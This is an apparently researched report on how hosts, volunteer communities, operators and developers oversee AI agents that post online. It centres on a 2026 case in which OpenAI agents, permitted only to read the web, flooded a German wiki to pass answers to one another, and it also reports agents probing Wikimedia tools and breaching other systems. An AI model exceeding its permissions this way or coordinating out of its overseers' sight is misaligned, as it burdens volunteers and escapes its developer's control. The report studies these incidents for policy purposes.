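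Developers who train on a community's reactions also need a separate check on honesty. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest when it was trying to persuade. A community could supply the examples and report fabrications, but the developer would have to use them in training.

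If an agent does save a community's feedback, it should record who gave it, when, and for which site. Suppose the moderators warn agents about the wrong command and correct the warning a week later. If an agent kept those details, its operator could find the saved warning and everything the agent had derived from it. Without them, the operator would have to either leave the mistake in place or wipe the whole memory, including whatever the agent had learned correctly.

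## Who can stop an agent, and who answers for it?

In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI began posting on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. The wiki was almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers who later found the posts think OpenAI had given the agents timed research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. The agents used the wiki to pass answers to one another. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it could read the agents' instructions and switch them off. But for about three weeks, the only person who visibly tried to stop them was a volunteer who could do little more than delete pages.

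### The German wiki incident

The volunteer, one of the wiki's moderators, first noticed spam posts on 2 June, and the activity had grown by 16 June, according to Business Today (2026). Cornelißen reports that the moderator spent every evening for weeks deleting pages by hand (*Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, 2026). At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents created nearly 4,600 pages in all, whereas people had written 2,640 since 2001. Deleting all the agents' pages at 100 a day would take about 46 days.

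On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents stopped editing it the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and shut it down. That seems likely, but the visits don't show who in the company knew about it or how much they understood.

The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, published their report on 4 September, and Reuters covered it the same day. OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, 76 days after the first visits from its network.

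Counts of the edits range from about 15,000 to 18,000, partly because they cover different sites. The researchers counted about 18,000 across all the sites in their report. For DseWiki alone, Reuters reported more than 15,000 and SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000.

The reports also differ on how long the editing lasted. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says roughly two months, but SiliconANGLE dates the first successful edit to 24 May, which makes it just over four weeks. Cornelißen's dates for six affected wikis run from 11 May to 2 July. If these dates are right, some agents continued on other wikis for ten days after the editing stopped on DseWiki.

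### What each party knew and could do

| Party | What it knew, and when | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer moderator | From 2 June, that somebody was flooding the wiki | Delete pages and restore the front page |
| The host, Helmut Leitner | By 4 September at the latest, that agents had been active for months | Close the wiki to open editing |
| OpenAI, as operator and developer | Probably from 21 June, that its agents were posting; it also had their instructions | Stop the agents, tell the wiki and change the models |
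| The outside researchers | From late August, what the agents had written and which network addresses they had used | Publish their findings |

The moderator had clues about who was responsible. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which rents computers to many customers. Microsoft could have traced the addresses to a customer, but a volunteer can't make it name that customer.

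The moderator noticed the agents in June, before anyone from OpenAI's network visited the site, although The Next Web writes that nobody noticed them until late August. The moderator had no reliable way to warn anyone who could switch the agents off.

OpenAI attributed its silence to how it classified the incident. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company treated that as a security breach and disclosed it. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and it had usually reported misalignment in research publications. A break-in differs from unwanted posts, but the moderator had the same pages to delete under either classification, and someone who looks after an old wiki is unlikely to learn about a problem from an AI company's research.

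There may have been other reasons. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says that company officials had known for weeks and kept the matter private while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

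Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides space and software for six of the affected wikis. On 4 September, more than ten weeks after the agents had left, he posted a notice that anyone who wanted to edit DseWiki would need a password from him. This ended 25 years of open editing. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that OpenAI had still not contacted him by 9 September. Leitner told them that responsibility lay "with the people and organizations behind it", not with the machine.

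The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. After they published the data, other people searched the web for the same names and phrases and soon found more sites. Their counts ranged from 12 to 23. Reuters could not verify each site, but every investigator it spoke to had found more than ten. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki, built by a high-school teacher, that received close to 30 edits between May and July. A teacher would probably have taken so few edits for ordinary spam, because recognising the pattern required comparing many sites.

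Outsiders had no access to the agents' instructions or to OpenAI's records. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* notes that nobody had yet traced most of the newly found sites to a company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep specified information about what their agents do and give it to incident investigators on request. It argues that an agent's tool use and written reasoning can help explain an incident. Such records could have shown whether OpenAI's instructions encouraged the agents on DseWiki to share answers, which outsiders can't determine from the posts alone.

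### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The Wikimedia Foundation then checked its own sites for OpenAI's agents and published the results on 5 October. It believes it found them, though it could not be certain who ran the accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the findings at length. Almost all of the agents' edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers these potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate.

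Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval from its volunteers, but nobody had requested it for the agents. The policy relies on operators knowing that their programs will edit. If OpenAI expected its agents only to read, nobody there would have thought to apply.

The agents also made millions of automated requests, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agents seemed to have triggered a partial outage of that service. The foundation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, said only that the traffic "may have contributed". Volunteers could have found the edits, but they would have needed the foundation's server records to connect the traffic to OpenAI.

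Even with a security team, the foundation did not publish its findings until nearly five months after the outage. It expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. A small wiki could not pay for even a tiny part of such an investigation, and it would not have the records.

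Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation has complained that AI companies leave others to bear the burden of their agents' behaviour. At a minimum, it wants website owners to be able to "easily identify" AI companies' systems and choose how to deal with them. Signed identification could make this possible, but only if the developer's network automatically signs every request, because an agent that is already ignoring its limits can't be relied on to identify itself. OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated the findings and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

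### What hosts owe the people they ban

The law gives hosts, operators and developers different duties, and much of it predates AI agents. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States, of which only the AI Act was written specifically for AI.

| Rule | In force since | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | February 2024 | Hosts of all sizes | Requires reasons for removing or demoting a post or suspending an account |
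| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | February 2024 | Online platforms, except small ones | Requires a free complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | February 2024 | Online platforms, except small ones | Lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Developers and professional operators | Requires disclosure of some AI systems and AI-generated content |
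| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Requires them to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| US Communications Decency Act, Section 230 | 1996 | Hosts and users | Protects them from most lawsuits over other people's posts |
| California Business and Professions Code, section 17941 | July 2019 | Operators | Bans some deceptive uses of undeclared bots |

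The Digital Services Act helps people a platform has wrongly banned. When Meta rejected Camille Hanson's appeal, it told her she could not request another review. A user in the EU could take such a case to an outside body, although that body's decision would not bind Meta. Article 20 of the Act also bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, which limits the risk that the same software makes a mistake and then confirms it.

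These rights belong to the people and organisations that use a site, so an agent's operator can complain but the agent has no rights under the Act. An operator who loses fifty accounts could have an agent write a complaint about each. Article 23 partly deals with this by requiring platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints for a time from anyone who often submits obviously unfounded ones. Article 17 lets hosts remove deceptive, high-volume commercial content without giving reasons, so they don't have to help spammers understand their filters.

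Volunteer moderators fit less well into the Act. It defines content moderation as something the provider of a service does, so it is unclear whether a ban by a subreddit's volunteers counts. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. A hobby wiki may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers services normally provided for payment. Someone whom a small project mistakes for an agent may therefore have no legal right to an appeal.

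American law gives hosts much more freedom. Section 230 generally prevents people from suing a site over what its users post, and also protects good-faith decisions to remove material. It covers any "provider or user" of an online service, so it can protect volunteer moderators as well as companies. (The Digital Services Act's protection for hosts is narrower, because Article 6 removes it if they know about illegal content and don't act promptly.)

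Section 230 protects hosts from liability for content that others create, but it doesn't protect anyone who helped to create it. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, would therefore have had little chance of winning a defamation suit against GitHub for hosting the attack that the agent MJ Rathbun published on him. He could have sued the unnamed operator and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's records. He might also have tried to sue the companies whose models the agent used, arguing that they helped to create the text. But how far the immunity covers a language model's output is still disputed, and he would have had to show which company's model wrote the article.

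### What operators and developers must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers of AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This should cover an agent sold to answer questions on forums. It probably doesn't cover an agent meant only to read the web, even if it starts posting, because the duty depends on what the developer intended the system to do.

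The same article requires an operator to disclose AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an agent that posts political news without supervision is more likely to need a label than one whose operator checks each post. However, the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Hobbyists seem especially likely to leave an agent unattended, yet they may have no duty to label anything it writes.

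In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also extended the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to the output of generators already on the market. It did not postpone the basic duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

California's bot law is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, but only if this is meant to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. It applies only on sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. It would not cover DseWiki, which is far too small, or MJ Rathbun, which wasn't selling anything or campaigning for votes. Since May 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI in consumer transactions if the customer asks, but most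 forum conversations are not consumer transactions.

### The European Commission's first cases

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The article sets no fixed deadline, though Nolan says it sets one of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Specific deadlines appear in a code of practice that OpenAI has signed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code allows five days after a developer becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

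If OpenAI became aware of the wiki posts on 21 June, and if the posts counted as serious harm, the 15-day deadline would have been 6 July. It is doubtful that they counted. The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

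Even a prompt report would not have helped the moderator, because these reports go to the authorities. The code doesn't require developers to make them public, and Article 55 doesn't require a developer to tell the owner of an affected site. Nolan writes that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents at all. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told her that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

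The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The activity on the six wikis ended a month before these powers took effect, which could complicate punishing OpenAI for it.

The first test concerns the more serious cases of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the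 use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The reported investigations are about the breaches, and it isn't clear that they will examine the wiki posts.

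Both companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agents reached other people's websites. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody planned these breaches. If the companies are right, a developer would have fewer duties for an unreleased agent that escapes than for a released product that works as intended.

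### Should developers pay for the damage?

A developer can follow every disclosure rule and still leave others to pay for the damage its agent causes. Greig reports that at a US Senate hearing around the start of October, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for such damage. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers over defective designs or a failure to warn of dangers. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission in 2025 withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove what caused their loss.

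The argument for liability is strong when a developer runs its own agents. OpenAI chose the task and the limits, and it could have monitored what the agents sent to other sites far more easily than a moderator could delete thousands of pages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Even if AI's benefits outweigh its harms overall, it doesn't follow that volunteers should bear the harms while AI companies and their customers get most of the benefits.

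The argument is weaker when someone else runs the agent. A developer can't supervise a model that an operator has downloaded, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. Making developers pay for everything their models write could also encourage them to read all their customers' work or to stop releasing models for download. It seems fairer to hold operators responsible for the tasks and limits they set, and developers for faults in the model and for the tests they run themselves. But that would leave Shambaugh with nobody to sue if the operator stayed anonymous and the model had no obvious fault.

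The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove that the producer was careless. But the directive covers only certain losses, such as injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. A volunteer's lost time would probably not count, and it is unclear whether agents in an internal test are on the market.

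Small losses are also rarely worth suing over. If the DseWiki moderator worked two hours every evening from 2 to 22 June, a claim for those 42 hours at €25 an hour would be worth €1,050, much less than a lawyer would charge to prove who ran the agents. A fixed payment for each affected site, or a regulator that could collect many small claims in one case, would suit this kind of harm better. Neither would work unless the developer had to tell site owners that its agents had been on their sites.

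### When nobody is watching the agent

The hardest case is an agent whose operator has lost interest. Suppose someone downloads a model, runs an agent on a rented server as a hobby and forgets about it. The agent keeps answering questions on a small volunteer forum, and in one answer it tells readers to run a command that deletes their backups.

The forum's moderators can delete the answer and ban the account. If they send a warning, only the agent will read it. The developer can't monitor or withdraw the downloaded copy. The AI Act's exemption for personal use probably covers the operator, and California's bot law doesn't apply because the agent isn't selling anything. A reader who lost a week's work could sue the operator for negligence, but would first have to find them.

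The company that rents out the server knows who pays for it and can turn the server off. Its terms probably forbid abuse, and the moderators can complain to the company if they trace the agent's network address to it. But the company can't easily tell whether the agent's advice was wrong or the moderators just dislike AI, and the agent may have posted only a few times a day. If the company does nothing, the agent can keep posting on other sites until the operator remembers it or the payments stop.

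## Who has the right to set the rules for AI agents?

The law gives some people the right to be told why they were banned and to appeal, but it mostly leaves hosts and communities to decide whether AI agents may post. On a programming forum, the company that owns the servers could admit agents that the volunteer moderators don't want, or the volunteers could bar agents that many readers find useful. In either case, the losing side could reasonably question the other's right to decide.

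Whether someone has the right to set rules for AI agents depends on whether the people affected had a say in the rules, whether the rules are made and enforced fairly, and whether the results are good. Rules may meet some of these criteria but not others. For example, a forum owner may write sensible rules and apply them evenly without consulting anyone, and a vote open to every member may produce a rule that nobody can enforce.

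Having the right to decide is also different from having people accept the decision. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) call this acceptance "perceived legitimacy" in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. A survey can measure only acceptance, not the right to decide. Users might accept a company's decisions because of good publicity, or half of them might reject a fair procedure because they dislike the outcome.

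### The case for the host

Regulators and courts hold the company that hosts a site responsible for it, so it seems fair that the company should decide which programs may use its servers. This argument is weaker in the United States, where Section 230 shields hosts from most lawsuits.

A host can also treat operators alike. If one subreddit welcomes an agent's answers about databases and another bans the agent for posting them, the operator may well find the difference arbitrary. A large host can also pay people who took no part in the original decision to hear appeals, whereas volunteers often have to judge a complaint about a friend.

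Hosts don't always treat users equally. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored, cites research showing that platforms moderate political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans more often than other users. That difference doesn't prove that moderators judged similar posts differently. But the study also notes that platforms don't always adequately explain why they removed a post, which makes unequal treatment hard to rule out.

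The host's main weakness is that users have almost no say. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) define centralised moderation by this feature in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* Users don't elect Reddit's executives, who answer to shareholders. The defence that people consent to a site's rules by staying is plausible for a small forum with several rivals, but less so for Facebook, because anyone who leaves over its rules on agents also loses touch with the friends and groups still there.

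### The case for the community

Volunteers spend their own time dealing with agents' mistakes, so they have a strong claim to decide how much machine-written work they will check. On Wikipedia, they also have to defend a proposed rule in public before it can pass. Volunteers can also adapt rules to their own community, as matplotlib does by keeping easy tasks for beginners.

This claim is weaker when a rule affects people who do none of the checking. For example, readers who would have used an agent's answer lose it when a rule blocks it, even though they had no vote on the rule.

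The volunteers who do vote may not resemble the people they decide for. In a 2018 survey, 84.7% of contributors to English Wikipedia identified as male. Experienced members also know where discussions take place and how to argue in them, so a process open to everyone can still favour insiders. A participant in *Factors Influencing Online Mental Health Forum Use*, a British study, called forum moderators "little dictators" who remove posts because they dislike the author. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but the risk exists wherever the same few people write the rules, enforce them and hear appeals.

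Outsiders who want to change a community's rules may also be barred from recruiting supporters. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that editors banned Sanger indefinitely for calling on his followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content. Sanger has long accused the site of left-wing bias and presented the ban as further proof. A rule against canvassing protects discussions from crowds recruited by one side, but it also makes it harder for critics to outvote the insiders they complain about. AI agents strengthen the case for such a rule because one operator can use them to produce many supporters without persuading anyone.

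### Can a few dozen editors decide for everyone?

English Wikipedia banned AI-generated article text in March 2026 by a reported vote of 40 to 2. The site had 55.7 million registered accounts in late November. Most of them are inactive, but 42 people is still a tiny group to set a rule for an encyclopedia read worldwide.

The best defence is that the rule limits only what editors may add to Wikipedia and leaves everyone free to publish AI-written articles elsewhere. Wikipedia's licence lets critics copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it with AI. Any editor could have joined the discussion and can propose a change to the rule. The participants probably also included the people who clean up after AI, who know more about the problem than a random sample of readers would.

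However, an open discussion gives people a say only if they know about it, and hardly any readers follow Wikipedia's policy pages. Those who do may have unusually strong opinions. Larger votes elsewhere produced much less agreement. German Wikipedia's ban received 208 of 316 votes, or 65.8%. According to The Decoder, several opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, or 211 votes. Even some supporters thought that including discussion pages was excessive, so the ban's stricter terms may explain part of the difference in agreement.

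The volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, used a more formal procedure in August 2026. *General Resolution* (2026) records three weeks of discussion and a two-week vote among a fixed electorate of 1,045 developers. Voters ranked eight proposals and "None of the above". Judging by the published counts, at least 409 developers voted, or 39%.

Debian required each proposal to have at least 1.5 times the square root of the electorate in supporters, or about 49 people in this case. Under this formula, Wikipedia's 40 supporters would be enough only for an electorate of up to about 711, and English Wikipedia has many more active editors.

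Debian's developers rejected a ban on AI tools, the strictest proposal in the vote. It would have changed the project's founding Social Contract and needed three supporters for every opponent, but only 144 developers ranked it above "None of the above", while 257 ranked it below. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors are responsible for whatever they submit, and a human who remains accountable should oversee any large automated change.

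The ballot format may have mattered as much as the turnout. Another proposal, "Debian is created by humans", would have barred AI output from direct contributions while letting people use AI for research. Developers preferred it to "None of the above" by 213 to 192, so it might have passed on its own. But they preferred the winning text to it by 251 to 139. A yes-or-no vote on a single text can't show whether people would prefer another.

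Even this procedure didn't satisfy everyone. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes the winning proposal's author, who regretted "the loss of contributors" but thought Debian would have lost some whichever side won.

The English Wikipedia vote seems legitimate as a decision by volunteers about what work they will take on, especially since they can reverse it. It is a weaker basis for removing articles that readers already use. A wider announcement, a minimum turnout and a choice of several texts would each have strengthened the vote but taken more of the volunteers' time.

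### What people accept

Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) argued that users may accept a policy they disagree with if they believe the process behind it is fair. Pan and colleagues tested how much the process matters by showing 93 US Facebook users four posts each from a set of nine, most of them chosen because people disagreed strongly about whether Facebook should remove them. The researchers told the users that Facebook had removed each post or left it up, and that a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had made the decision. In fact, the researchers had assigned the decisions at random. The users then answered five questions about each process, on matters such as trust and fairness, which gave a score with a 20-point range.

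Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. People who agreed most strongly with the decision gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who disagreed most strongly, a gap about four times as large as the expert panels' advantage. Using an expert panel didn't noticeably reduce this gap. Although 51% of participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, 34% called it the least trustworthy.

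Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. They told respondents to imagine disagreeing with the decision, because legitimacy matters most when people disagree. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale. Every panel except the one in the second row had three members who did not discuss the case.

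| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Thirty members of the public, nationally representative, who passed a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.21 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced members of the public | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative members of the public | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
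| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated the head of the company no higher than a coin flip, which should worry hosts whose chief executives make the rules themselves. They didn't rate a trained policy team, which they might have trusted more. Increasing a public jury from three members to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 didn't raise it further. This suggests that people might object more to how editors came to take part in Wikipedia's vote than to how many there were. Republicans rated the best public juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite.

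Neither study included volunteer moderators. Pan and colleagues left them out because community moderation depends on local norms. The historians who moderate r/AskHistorians know the subject and can discuss cases, two of the features that respondents liked. But moderators aren't a representative sample of users, and they both make and apply the rules.

Some people would rather set the rules for themselves. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) cites a representative survey of 983 US adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting for hate speech to a platform-wide rule. The margin of error is about three points, so this is close to an even split. *Take the Power Back* (2026) nonetheless cites the same survey as showing that users prefer personal tools.

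Rashed and Jahanbakhsh make a broader case for personal control. They point out that a community's rules also apply to every member alike, even though people find different things harmful. Their browser extension blurs or rewrites only what each user wants to avoid. A similar setting could hide posts from declared agents for readers who find them annoying. It would do less for an encyclopedia, where everyone reads the same version of an article and volunteers have to check it whatever their own settings are. On the programming forum, hiding an agent's dangerous command from one reader wouldn't stop another from running it.

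International surveys show little agreement about who should be in charge. The Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford surveyed more than 13,500 people in ten countries, according to heise online's *Majority against the spread of fake news and threats of violence*. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) reports that 35% wanted platforms to take the lead in making social media safer, 31% individual users and 30% governments. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that support for governments ranged from 14% in Slovakia to 37% in Germany and France. These figures don't separate volunteer communities from individual users, so they don't show whether people would prefer a platform or its volunteer moderators to be in charge.

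All of this evidence concerns posts in general, and people may feel differently about AI accounts. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the nearest recent study, surveyed 200 US adults. Participants were far more willing to support the existence of socially intelligent agents for others than to use them themselves. Community members who avoid agents therefore may not want to ban them. The survey didn't establish whom people would trust to write the rules.

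### Is anyone wronged when an agent is excluded?

When a site bans an AI agent by mistake, it is less clear who has a complaint than when it bans a person. It could be the operator, the readers or the agent itself.

Operators have an interest in speaking through a tool. Banning their agents restricts that interest much less than banning the operators themselves, because they can still write posts by hand. Similarly, a town that bans loudspeakers at night limits how people speak but not what they may say. The comparison works less well for people who can't easily type or write in the site's language. An agent may be their only practical way to take part, which gives them a good case for an exception. Someone who wants to post in a hundred communities at once has a much weaker case, because that convenience depends on volunteers' time.

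Readers have an interest in both useful content and knowing whom they are dealing with. TomWikiAssist's competent article on Long Bets is now a redirect to another page, according to The Wikipedian, so readers may have lost something useful. The Zurich researchers ignored the second interest when they experimented on r/changemyview without its members' consent. An accurate article can serve readers equally well whoever wrote it, but in a discussion where people offer personal experience, the author's identity is part of what readers came for.

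The most contested claim is that the agent itself has standing, meaning that others can wrong it. TomWikiAssist seemed to make this claim on its blog. 404 Media reports that it complained there that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. The complaint is poor evidence that the agent was wronged, because a model trained on human writing can produce indignant prose whether or not anything has harmed it, and the operator admitted that he might have suggested the posts.

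An agent would have standing only if it had interests of its own, perhaps because it can suffer or because it is worse off when its aims are frustrated. Whether any AI system meets that condition is disputed. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about systems that could have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average agreement that developers should adopt safeguards now against the harms and risks of such systems was 1.43. Average agreement that such systems should never be built was 0.20 among the public and −0.70 among researchers. The public evidently wants precautions, but this doesn't show that people think a forum wrongs today's agents by banning them.

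Even if an agent had interests, that alone wouldn't give it a right to join an online community. People have moral standing, yet Wikipedia may block them for breaking its rules. An agent's moral standing would give others a reason not to treat it cruelly, which is a much smaller demand than membership.

Granting AI agents a right to help make the rules would be even harder. If every agent counted as someone affected by the rules, an operator could gain influence by starting more agents, and people would lose their say.

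One episode in the TomWikiAssist case shows how the three views differ. The Wikipedian reports that an editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, the model inside the agent, and the agent stopped responding. A second attempt days later failed, and records on GitHub suggested the operator had changed the code in between. If the agent was only a tool, the editor had switched off a machine that was running on Wikipedia without permission, and at most the operator could object. Readers lost nothing. If the agent had standing, the editor had silenced a participant in the middle of a dispute and would have needed a better reason than convenience.

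### What an appeal by an agent could mean

An appeal would take a different form depending on whose interest it protected.

| Whose interest counts | Who may appeal | What they would argue | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | The operator, who may have the agent draft the text | The account broke no rule, or the penalty was too harsh | Permission to run the agent again |
| The readers' | Any reader or member | The removed text was accurate and useful | The return of the text, with a person responsible for it |
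| The agent's | The agent, or someone who represents it | The ban harmed the agent without good reason | Readmission, or only more considerate treatment |

If the right to appeal belongs to the operator, moderators can require the operator to come forward, using a pseudonym if the site allows it. They can also limit each operator to one appeal, however many accounts the ban covered. TomWikiAssist's operator would have had little to argue, because the agent had called the block fair, but he could have applied for the approval the agent lacked.

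If readers have the right to appeal, the agent doesn't need to come back. A reader who wants the Long Bets article could ask to have it restored on terms like those in Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal. This works only if people can still see what moderators removed, so it is easier on a wiki with a public history than on a platform that deletes posts without a trace.

Giving an agent its own right of appeal makes it hard to say who is appealing. The operator may have replaced the model since the ban but kept the notes and the account name. If the operator ran fifty copies, it is unclear whether they would share one appeal or have one each. The agent might also need a representative other than its operator, because the operator may have their own reasons for wanting it to keep posting. A site would have to settle these points before it could hear the case, and small forums don't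 have the time to do so.

As a precaution, moderators could read one short statement from any blocked account, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, and then close the discussion. This takes little work and doesn't require them to settle whether agents have standing. Even if an agent has none, its statement may contain useful evidence, such as a source showing that a deleted answer was correct.

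The same reasoning applies to courtesy. TomWikiAssist objected to the word "clanker", and if it could not feel insulted, the word did no direct harm. But moderators don't always know whether they are dealing with an agent or a person, and a person mistaken for an agent would feel the insult. The Wikipedian quotes an editor who saw no practical difference between handling an agent and handling a human who pretends to be one. If moderators reject every appeal that reads as machine-written, they will also reject any from people who used a chatbot because English is their second language.

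## How can platform and community oversight be combined?

Hosts and communities can each claim the right to set rules for AI agents, but neither can handle all the oversight alone. A site that combines the two has to settle who does which part and who decides when they disagree. In Community Notes, X runs the algorithm and contributors vote. Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon divide the work differently, and a research tool called Botender lets communities design their own agents.

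### A site-wide minimum with local rules on top

Reddit sets minimum rules for the whole site, and each subreddit can add stricter ones. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, filed with the state of California, calls this arrangement "akin to a democracy". The comparison overstates users' power, since they don't elect the company's leaders and usually don't elect the moderators.

An agent therefore has to satisfy two sets of rules. Reddit wants it to carry the [App] label, and PPC Land quotes the heading of Huffman's announcement as "bots must wear name tags". Each subreddit then decides whether a labelled agent may post there, and can also ban AI-written comments that Reddit and other subreddits allow.

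Platform and community oversight together should catch more than either would alone, but they can still miss a lot. In the Zurich experiment, 13 of the 34 accounts escaped both r/changemyview's moderators and Reddit's filters. Reddit introduced its human checks a year later, so the same experiment might go differently now.

The main weakness is that Reddit decides which tools its communities have. Many subreddits turn away accounts that are new or have little karma, the score that users earn from votes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, reports that Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds, which newcomers can't see, and that it promises better detection instead. A minimum account age is crude, but volunteer moderators know what it does. If the new detection works poorly, they will have to deal with the bots it misses.

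### Labels that users choose

Bluesky is a social network built on the AT Protocol, an open standard that other people's apps and servers can also use. Under Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), the company enforces baseline rules and keeps the final decision, but anyone can run a labelling service. These services tag posts and accounts with labels such as "spam" or "AI agent". Users choose which services to subscribe to, and the app hides or blurs posts based on the labels. Bluesky's own labeller is built into its app, so other services add to the company's moderation rather than replace it.

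A reader who finds agents annoying can hide them without stopping others from asking them questions. A labelling service's mistakes affect only its subscribers, who can leave.

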